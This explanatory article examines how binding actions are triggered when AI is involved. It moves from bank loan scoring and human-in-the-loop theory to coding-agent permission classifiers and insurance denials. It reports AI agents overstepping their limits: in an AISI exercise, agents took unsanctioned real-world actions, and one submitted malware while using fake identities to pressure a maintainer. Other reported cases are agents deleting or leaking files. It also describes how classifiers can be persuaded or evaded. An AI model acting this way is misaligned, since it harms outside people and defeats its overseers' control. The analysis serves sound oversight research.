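# Who or what triggers a binding action when AI is involved: human approval, organisational rules, technical limits and automated decisions

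## What it means to trigger a binding action

A binding action changes someone's legal position, money, liberty, safety or data and takes effect without a further decision. Examples are a bank refusing a loan and a police officer making an arrest. Many organisations now use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), in the steps leading to such acts. But an AI system's output is only a number, a label or some text, and it binds nobody until something turns it into an act. This may be a person, an organisation's procedure, a device with a fixed limit or another program. Engineers have studied how to divide such work between people and machines since at least the 1970s, and lawyers and philosophers have since asked who should answer for the results.

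Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €12,000 loan to buy a car. A credit agency's file on her includes a phone bill she paid four months late. A scoring company's model turns the file into a number, 540. The bank's software compares 540 with a cut-off of 580 and displays "decline" on a loan officer's screen. The officer clicks "confirm", and a mail system sends the refusal letter.

Several people and organisations made decisions that led to the refusal. The phone company decided to report the late bill, and the people who built the scoring model decided how heavily a late bill should weigh. A committee at the bank chose 580 as the cutoff, probably months earlier and without knowing that this applicant existed. The loan officer decided to confirm the refusal, perhaps after twenty seconds. Only the officer's click changed anything for the applicant, because her application was open until then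 and the refusal needed no further decision to stand.

The click is therefore the decision point, the moment when a binding action is either triggered or held back, but only if the officer could have done something else. If the screen has only a "confirm" button, or if the bank disciplines officers who depart from the recommendation, the decision point comes earlier, at the comparison with 580. It can come earlier still. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

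### Four kinds of trigger

The trigger is whatever sets off the binding action at the decision point. With a human trigger, one person must first approve or command the action, as when a customer types a code to make a bank transfer go through. With an organisational trigger, a procedure must first be completed. For example, a charity may require two signatures on its cheques, so that neither signatory can pay out money alone.

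A household circuit breaker is a technical trigger. It cuts the current when the flow passes a preset limit, whether the circuit feeds a kettle or a patient's oxygen pump, because it measures only current. An automated trigger, by contrast, assesses the individual case. For example, a card company's fraud software compares a payment with the cardholder's habits and blocks it without an employee looking at it.

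Some people in AI safety favour circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set limit, because they work even when nobody understands the system. Manheim (2018) contrasts them with provable safety envelopes, which guarantee that a system will stay within safe bounds but are possible only when someone fully understands its dynamics. However, a circuit breaker also stops harmless activity that crosses the limit. Manheim proposes an intermediate approach, a set of rule-of-thumb limits that change with circumstances.

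Such halfway devices suggest that the difference between technical and automated triggers is one of degree. A breaker that measures one quantity could be given a second condition, then ten more, then a weight for each condition, and finally a training procedure to set the weights. No single step in this series marks the start of judging the case, and even the fraud software ends by comparing a score with a threshold. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, likewise counts both systems that follow fixed rules and those that use machine learning as automated decision-making. The systems differ in how much information about the particular case goes into the measurement. The bank's cut-off of 580 is as mechanical as any breaker, but the score of 540 compared with it is an assessment of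 one woman's record. If no officer were involved, the score and the cut-off would together form an automated trigger.

### Who may say yes, and what silence does

"Human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person's part in such a process, covers four different powers. Proposing means putting an action forward, approving means giving the consent it requires, vetoing means stopping an action that would otherwise go ahead, and executing means carrying it out. In the loan example, the software proposes, the officer approves and the mail system executes. A supervisor who can pull letters out of the evening post has a veto. A bank could claim to have a human in the loop if a person held any one of these powers, even if that person was a clerk who only put printed refusals into envelopes.

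Software for building AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through other software, often separates proposing an action from approving and executing it. *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for one such toolkit, Strands Agents, describes how this works. The agent proposes an action by calling a tool, and the toolkit pauses before anything runs. If the tool is on an allowed list, or the developer has marked it as trusted, the call goes ahead without a person reviewing it. Any other call goes to a person, who either approves it or cancels it. Whoever wrote the list has therefore approved a whole class of actions in advance.

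A pause of this kind also sets the default, which is what the system does if nobody responds. Here, it does nothing. Other systems act unless somebody stops them, and the two can look alike because both have a person at a screen with a button. Suppose the bank's software proposes 200 refusals a day, four of them mistaken, and the staff have time to review half. If every refusal needs approval, 100 applicants wait, whereas if refusals go out unless someone objects by five o'clock, 100 letters are sent unread and about two of them are wrong. Waiting is not always the safer default, because an applicant can lose the car during the delay, and an overheating furnace causes harm if nobody acts.

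Baum and Laux, who work on AI governance, base their classification on whether a process can produce an output without a particular person's contribution. If it cannot, that person is in the loop, and Baum and Laux call the arrangement a gate. If the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, the person is on the loop, and they call the arrangement a switch. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine. Someone with a veto who watches an output and lets it pass has made no causal difference to it, but watching still has value because that person would have vetoed a bad output.

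In everyday use, a person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can watch and stop it, and a person out of the loop has no part in it. In Baum and Laux's example, one car combines all three arrangements. It asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks a new route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. Someone may still have adjusted the brake's sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux also count as a form of control over all future cases. The bank committee exercised the same kind of control when it chose 580. Periodic review also affects future cases. An audit next week may find that the model weighs late phone bills too heavily, but by then the letter will already have been sent.

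This vocabulary builds on an older attempt to grade automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and gave rise to a ten-level scale. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides and acts without human input. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) pointed out that one number cannot describe a whole system, and applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The bank in the example has almost completely automated the first two steps and the mailing, but a person still has to click to approve the choice.

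On the scale, level 5 means that the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and level 6 means that the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux object that the default reverses between these levels, yet the scale presents this change of kind as one more increment. The objection seems right, at least for anyone who wants to know what happens if the human does not respond.

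An approval requirement still does little if the person approves everything. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. Experienced readers and novices alike were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The EDPS also cites a risk-scoring tool that the police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases, in which a person formally triggers the action but the software's assessment determines the outcome.

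The EDPS observes that, bias aside, an operator may doubt the output and still let it stand for fear of the consequences if the machine later proves right. Baum and Laux conclude that a prepared person with a veto can protect people better than a distracted person whose approval is required. But the distinction between gate and switch does not guarantee this. If the person with the veto is equally distracted, the veto is worse than required approval because errors go through by default.

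### Counting the questions put to a person

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead classify the same arrangements by the questions that the software sends to the person. They model the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot work out. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. The program does not contain the oracle's workings, and the model does not require the person's answers to be correct or consistent over time.

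A query counts as real only if the program can take different branches after it and those branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. A request for an opinion is not a real query if the answer has no effect on what the program does next. Adding an emergency stop does not make it real, because stopping produces no output.

In passive monitoring, also called trivial monitoring, the program makes no real query. The person can let the program finish or halt it, and any result depends only on the input; mathematically, the machine computes a total function. In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query, then stops and outputs the person's answer (a many-one reduction). In an involved interaction, the program can query the person repeatedly, with no limit fixed beforehand, and compute between queries (a Turing reduction).

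Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. If it shows the driver one route to accept or reject, the driver is only monitoring. If it shows several and the driver picks one, that is an endpoint action. An involved interaction would start with where and when to travel, then move on to the kinds of road and the number of stops. The example also exposes a weakness in the formalism, which they acknowledge. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to a single choice from a list of every combination of answers, so they count as an endpoint action. But a driver can answer twenty questions and could not read a list of 1,048,576 combinations.

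Chiodo and colleagues' model can classify the same arrangement differently from Baum and Laux's. A loan officer might be able to confirm or block a refusal but not grant the loan. For Baum and Laux, this officer is in the loop, because no refusal letter goes out unless the officer confirms it. Chiodo and colleagues would call it trivial monitoring, because the officer cannot change what the letter says. The two classifications are compatible, since the first concerns whether the act happens and the second concerns its content. An applicant who is told only that there is a human in the loop therefore doesn't learn whether that person could have granted the loan.

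Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is feasible, partly because it makes a system easier to explain. Each real query reveals something about what the program is working on, which splits one large black box into a series of smaller ones that people can inspect in between. The same exchanges make it harder to assign legal responsibility, a trade-off they call unavoidable. If an officer and a program have exchanged forty queries and answers before a wrongful refusal, even a complete record may not show which answer or stretch of computation produced it. When the person only clicks once at the end, their contribution is clear but the reasoning behind the output remains hidden.

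The argument is conceptual, not based on measurements, and it probably claims too much. Courts can divide liability without finding the one decisive link. Chiodo and colleagues themselves cite British cases about workers who had breathed asbestos at several firms and developed a deadly cancer. Nobody could tell which firm's fibres had caused the disease, so the law lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure there. The person who is easiest to identify may also be the wrong one to hold responsible. The officer's name is easy to find in the bank's records, but the officer may have understood the refusal less than anyone else involved.

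### Causing, paying and explaining

Suppose the late phone bill belonged to another customer with the same name. The phone company's mistake caused the refusal, together with the model, the cut-off and the click. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate the applicant or bear a penalty, and it might fall on the bank. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, and a regulator would probably demand this from the bank's managers, who neither made the mistake nor clicked. "Responsible" can mean having caused the refusal, being liable for it or being accountable for it. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014) finds it unsurprising that people quarrel over responsibility for machines when they use the words so loosely.

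She disputes an argument in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) about machines that keep learning while in use. The argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary products. The user is responsible if a properly used candle burns the house down, while the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. An operating manual, whether written or implicit, transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, who learns from it what to expect.

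A learning machine disrupts the transfer of responsibility because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, and the operator gave no command that caused it. Such errors are not defects in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

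The main reply is that people chose to build and use the machine, and that they remain answerable for this choice even when they could not foresee a particular result. Johnson argues that only those who build, run, own or manage a system can bear moral responsibility for its results, and that the idea of a responsibility gap rests on mistaken assumptions about how technology develops and what responsibility is. Other critics she discusses dispute the condition that responsibility requires control. The law already imposes strict liability, under which a firm pays for certain harms whether or not it could have prevented them, and engineers have professional duties regarding risky products that still apply when the product behaves unexpectedly. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that a lift maker who hid the dangers might be responsible for selling the lift.

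The reply succeeds as an answer about liability and accountability. Whatever the model has learned, a legislature can make the bank pay and a regulator can make its managers explain its decisions. The reply is less successful on blame. If a bank tested its system carefully, warned its customers and still refused someone wrongly, strict liability would compensate the applicant without showing that anyone deserves reproach for the refusal. Matthias's argument is also weaker for systems that do not learn in use. A bank that fixes its scoring model before release can test the same model it will run, though testing will not reveal everything about a large neural network.

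Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes an opposite failure, in which blame falls on the wrong person or on only one of the many people responsible. The term is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by taking the blame for it, despite having had little control over it.

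Elish's leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission stressed the operators' failures, though it also described systemic problems at the plant. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse by shutting off the pumps, but she objects that the blame stopped with them, when others had designed the control room and managers had let a known fault with clogged filters continue. She raises the same concern about the safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

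The loan officer could end up in the same role. If the bank gives each officer 400 refusals a day to confirm, it will always be able to name someone as responsible when a refusal is wrong, but that person will have had only twenty seconds and a one-word recommendation to go on.

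## Coding agents: approval by the user or by a second model

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A programmer who uses one can end up in the same position as the loan officer with 400 refusals to confirm. An agent asked to tidy up a project might list the files, delete some, run the tests and upload the result. The binding action is any command with lasting effects, such as deleting a folder or emptying a database table, because the computer carries it out at once.

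Such commands have caused serious losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access by overwriting files, deleting them or leaking secrets such as passwords. Of the harmful cases with a clear outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse. People mostly report disasters, so the collection does not show how often agents cause them.

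### Asking the user

As in the Strands Agents toolkit, the language model only proposes commands, and the software around it, the harness, runs them or holds them back. *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page from the AI company Anthropic, describes a Manual mode in its coding agent Claude Code. In this mode, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user reads the command and approves or rejects it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. It has no deadline, but work stops until the user answers.

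The user can see the text of the command, but this may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues describe a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports. In about another 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Any alternative to the permission prompt would therefore replace a check that many users had already weakened or turned off.

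### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic released its replacement, auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks commands instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

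Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's machine and some on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches, picks those that look old and proposes a command to delete them from the server. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which the harness then checks the command.

The harness first looks for a rule that matches the command. A deny rule blocks the command, an allow rule usually lets it run, and an ask rule sends it to the user. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. If no rule matches, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder, except in a few protected locations. Programmers can usually inspect and reverse these edits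 with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including the command to delete the shared branches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. Any command it passes runs immediately. If it flags a command, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The deletion should be blocked at this second stage, since the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

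The second stage exists to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. However, on Anthropic's set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and can try a different approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. In sessions with no user to ask, a blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work, whereas Anthropic's original design ended the run.

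Auto mode combines several of the triggers described earlier. The allow rules work like the lists in Strands Agents, the classifier is an automated trigger, and the count of three or twenty blocks is a fixed limit after which the decision returns to a person. A command that the classifier passes runs whether or not anyone is watching, whereas in Manual mode a command does not run if the user doesn't respond.

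### What the classifier can know

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and any standing instructions for the project. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier to allow a bad command, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic also withholds the output of earlier commands because it may include text from a web page or file that is meant to manipulate an AI system, an attack known as prompt injection.

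In Anthropic's tests of alternative inputs, the classifier did worse on the real cases when it also received the explanations and outputs. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A second model that can't see the outputs of earlier commands can miss wrongful actions. If the agent proposes to cancel job 4817 on a shared computer, for example, only the output of an earlier command may show whose job that is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge the same recorded actions with and without the outputs. Even when the request stated which jobs the agent could touch, the models let through 60% of the wrongful cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. The outputs contained no hostile text, so the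 experiment did not test how well withholding them protects against it.

The user may never have said what the agent was allowed to do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in three companies' agents. Of 143 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the outputs.

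When the request included an added sentence stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the recorded violations instead of 67%, and blocked 2% of the permitted actions instead of 42%. Real users would get worse results, because the added sentences came from the test's own answer key and left nothing out.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people must stay involved because of this kind of ambiguity. They reason that no model, however capable, can work out a preference the user has not expressed, and that an attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model that checks it. In April 2026 they found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task and that none relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. The spread of auto mode has put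 that count out of date, but the argument about intent still holds. It supports asking people what they want more than asking them to approve each command, since a user can state a limit once, in ordinary language, before the agent starts.

### One dangerous prompt each

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers for what was described to them as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

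The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two rejected a command, which is enough to calculate how often both or neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

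Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

Two checks in series are most useful when they fail on different cases. If the classifier's and the testers' errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, in line with their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, but they refused six. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too, so multiplying the two miss rates underestimates the combined miss rate (9.5%, against an actual 10.4%). People might catch even fewer in practice, because these testers worked without a classifier, and automation bias might make a person less careful after learning that a model had approved the command.

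The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, the decline in attention as routine requests pile up. Part of the fall could have another cause, since people who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been careless from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

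### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

A catch rate is little help in predicting a classifier's daily performance without an assumption about how common dangerous actions are. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the August rate, the classifier stops about nine of the ten. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it also stops about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. Roughly four in five of the 49 blocks are therefore mistakes, and one dangerous action still runs.

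A person who read all 10,000 prompts and performed like the testers would stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions. If the same person instead read only the 9,951 actions that the classifier had passed, they would stop 0.06 more dangerous actions on average, or about one for every 175,000 prompts read.

Nearly one in five of the 49 blocked actions is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all proposals, so people would find dangerous actions more often if they reviewed only the blocked ones. This would correct false alarms but could not catch the dangerous action that the classifier let through.

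These figures combine rates from different samples. The 89% comes from staged commands in the August study, the 0.4% comes from Anthropic employees' work around the March launch, and the ten dangerous actions are an assumption. With the 17% miss rate from March, closer to two of the ten would get through. The comparison between person and classifier depends little on the assumed number, because doubling it doubles the number each catches.

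### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic sells the product that did best in the comparison. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the code in front of them, so they may have read commands less carefully than a programmer whose own customer database was at risk. The dangerous commands were also deliberately "clearly dangerous", whereas real accidents often involve actions that look reasonable but go slightly too far.

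The 52 cases from March are closer to real accidents, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% from August. Some of the March cases are in the set because an Anthropic employee refused the command, so people do sometimes catch real mistakes in their own work. The August experiment could not measure how often this happens.

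Anthropic had a model grade the harm in user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users were doing real work, but they chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of task in each. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions for more trivial reasons, auto mode would look safer than it is.

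Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded. The classifier explains little of this result, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. Outside testers, including Yang and colleagues, have since got unauthorised actions past the classifier.

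In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but he points to the 11% that the classifier missed and wants more independent confirmation. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This seems sound for valuable data, because limiting access works even when both the person and the classifier are wrong.

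### Rarity, stakes or the form of the question

Other evidence suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. Wauters (2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*) analysed about 409,000 decisions from a public browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players caught about two thirds of the threats.

The most obvious difference is that threats made up about a third of the commands in the game, whereas Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. Unlike the testers, the players also knew that they were looking for threats, and people search harder for something they expect to find. Both differences would make the players more likely to spot threats, so comparing the two groups cannot separate their effects.

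Stakes probably explain less of the gap, because neither group was protecting its own files, although the players lost points and time for mistakes, which may have kept them alert. The form of the question cannot explain much of it either, since both groups judged single commands.

In the game, the way a command looked affected whether players caught it. They missed 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands but approved one called "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. The name sounds harmless, but the script it ran sent data to an outside address. The game displayed the script in a log just above the prompt, but few players seem to have looked there.

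Anthropic's figures on plans also suggest that users pay less attention to single permission prompts, though less clearly than they first appear to. Before starting a large task, Claude Code can present a plan in ordinary language. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission prompts. A plan is easier to understand and comes at a natural pause. But users may reject a safe plan because they would rather build something differently, so the 39% partly reflects design preferences. The 3% is ambiguous too. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would approve 99.9% of prompts. A high approval rate therefore does not show by itself that people have stopped reading, and the staged commands are much better evidence of that.

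Differences in how rare dangerous commands were, and in how much people expected them, seem to best explain the gap between the game and the study. An experiment that varied only the share of dangerous commands would test this. Nobody has tested the effect of stakes in either setting, so it is unknown how well a worried programmer would perform on a live system.

Making people more suspicious also leads them to block safe commands. Players blocked a routine command to delete old build files 45% of the time, and only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A user who blocked one in five of the 9,990 harmless actions would stop nearly 2,000, compared with 40 for the classifier.

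### Attention as a budget

If answering requests depletes a reviewer's attention, each unnecessary request leaves less for a dangerous command later. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard scores each of 125 agent actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, n, reaches a capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one is 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), down to a minimum of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

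Sending more actions to the reviewer makes the system safer at first, because fewer dangerous ones get past the guard, but beyond a certain point it makes the system less safe. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones.

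Turan assumed that attention declines in this way and did not fit the curve to data from people, so the simulation shows only what would follow from such a decline. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. Better timing would do little for such weak reviewers, and the question they are asked would have to change.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one concerned with compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for people, but the result fits the finding that permission often depends on unwritten rules.

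Zhong and colleagues propose asking the user only once, after the agent has finished, about what has changed. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on a provisional version of the files, where it can inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. The user then sees a list of the files that the agent added, altered or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself, so the user decides at this final review instead of approving each command.

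Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes remained provisional, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interruptions than the usual setup, and the agents succeeded just as often. YoloFS protects only what the file system controls. It cannot undo the reading of a password, so it still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. It also cannot recall an email or restore a database on another company's server.

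### A maintainer who refused

In an incident in July 2026, people succeeded at a different kind of review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

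In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stresses that the conditions were unusual, because it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

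According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned that the contribution contained a program for installing malware. Two accounts that the agent controlled argued with Demir in public, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

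These two people had advantages that a user at a permission prompt usually lacks. They were reviewing one contribution from a stranger, whereas a user may be approving the hundredth command from a helpful assistant. They could read the code, run it safely and compare their views, and it stayed out of the project while they decided. Still, one success is not enough to estimate how often reviewers would catch such a contribution, and Demir nearly gave way. AISI describes the margin in several of the cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

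AISI's own staff were on the loop at best, since nobody had to approve the agents' actions and no system monitored the exercise as it ran. The security team stepped in when a general alarm showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, but by then the agent had submitted its code and contacted strangers.

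### Who answers for an approved command

Suppose the classifier approves a command that deletes a company's customer records. The user typed a vague request an hour earlier and never saw the command. In Manual mode, the user would at least have clicked to approve it. But if that was the user's two-hundredth approval that day, the user would have been close to becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

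Anthropic leaves customers to decide where to rely on auto mode. It warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. The August announcement still recommends that users themselves review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business is running live. Anthropic is more explicit about users' responsibility in the mode that skips all checks. The first time a user starts an interactive session with this mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does, and the program closes if they decline. Auto mode does not ask for this acceptance and only shows a notice with a link to the documentation when a session first starts in it by default.

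The customer suffers the loss first. Whether Anthropic would have to compensate them depends on the contract and the applicable law, and a warning in a manual does not settle that. Accountability is easier to assign, because Anthropic chose the classifier's model and rules and accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer false alarms. It could not have predicted this particular deletion, but it had measured and published a miss rate, so there is little room for the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Anthropic's position is closer to that of the bank committee that chose a cut-off of 580, knowing that some refusals would be wrong.

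The employer also has to explain its choices, because an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation or write ask rules that still send certain commands to a person. AISI, which had removed the safeguards in its own exercise, took responsibility for the result as an operator might, by publishing an account of its mistakes, contacting the people affected and tightening its controls on internet access.

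The advice to review high-stakes changes oneself makes sense only if the review differs from the one that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. An ask rule that covers only changes to the live database would produce few prompts, so the user would have reason to examine each one. Telling the agent "don't touch the live database" is less reliable. The classifier treats this instruction as grounds for a block, but it rereads the conversation at every check, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode. Someone has to write that rule before the agent starts work, and in a company this will often be an administrator rather than the programmer.

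## Medical insurance denials that need a clinician's signature

American health insurance is moving towards a rule that software may approve coverage for a treatment but only a qualified person may deny it. A coding agent's classifier, by contrast, can refuse a command without human approval.

Suppose a doctor recommends a steroid injection near the spine for a 70-year-old woman with back pain. Her insurer may require prior authorisation, which means the doctor asks before the treatment whether the insurer will cover it. Otherwise, the doctor gives the injection and sends a bill, and the insurer decides in a claim review whether to pay. Both reviews usually depend on medical necessity, meaning whether this patient needs this treatment. The binding action is the insurer's refusal to cover the injection. The doctor may still give it, but somebody else has to pay. Patients therefore often go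 without treatment if the insurer refuses beforehand, and if it refuses after the injection, the bill still has to be paid.

About half of the people on Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

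### Who may say no

*California SB 1120* (2024) is among the most explicit versions of the rule. Software used in these reviews "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based even partly on medical necessity. The determination of medical necessity "shall be made only by a licensed physician or a ..." who is competent in the clinical issues. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. If the insurer refuses, its letter to the doctor must give the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number.

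An insurer normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, or at most 72 hours in urgent cases. If it doesn't respond in time, the request is not automatically approved, so the patient has to wait. An insurer that cannot decide in time must explain why, and the regulator can fine it for missing a deadline.

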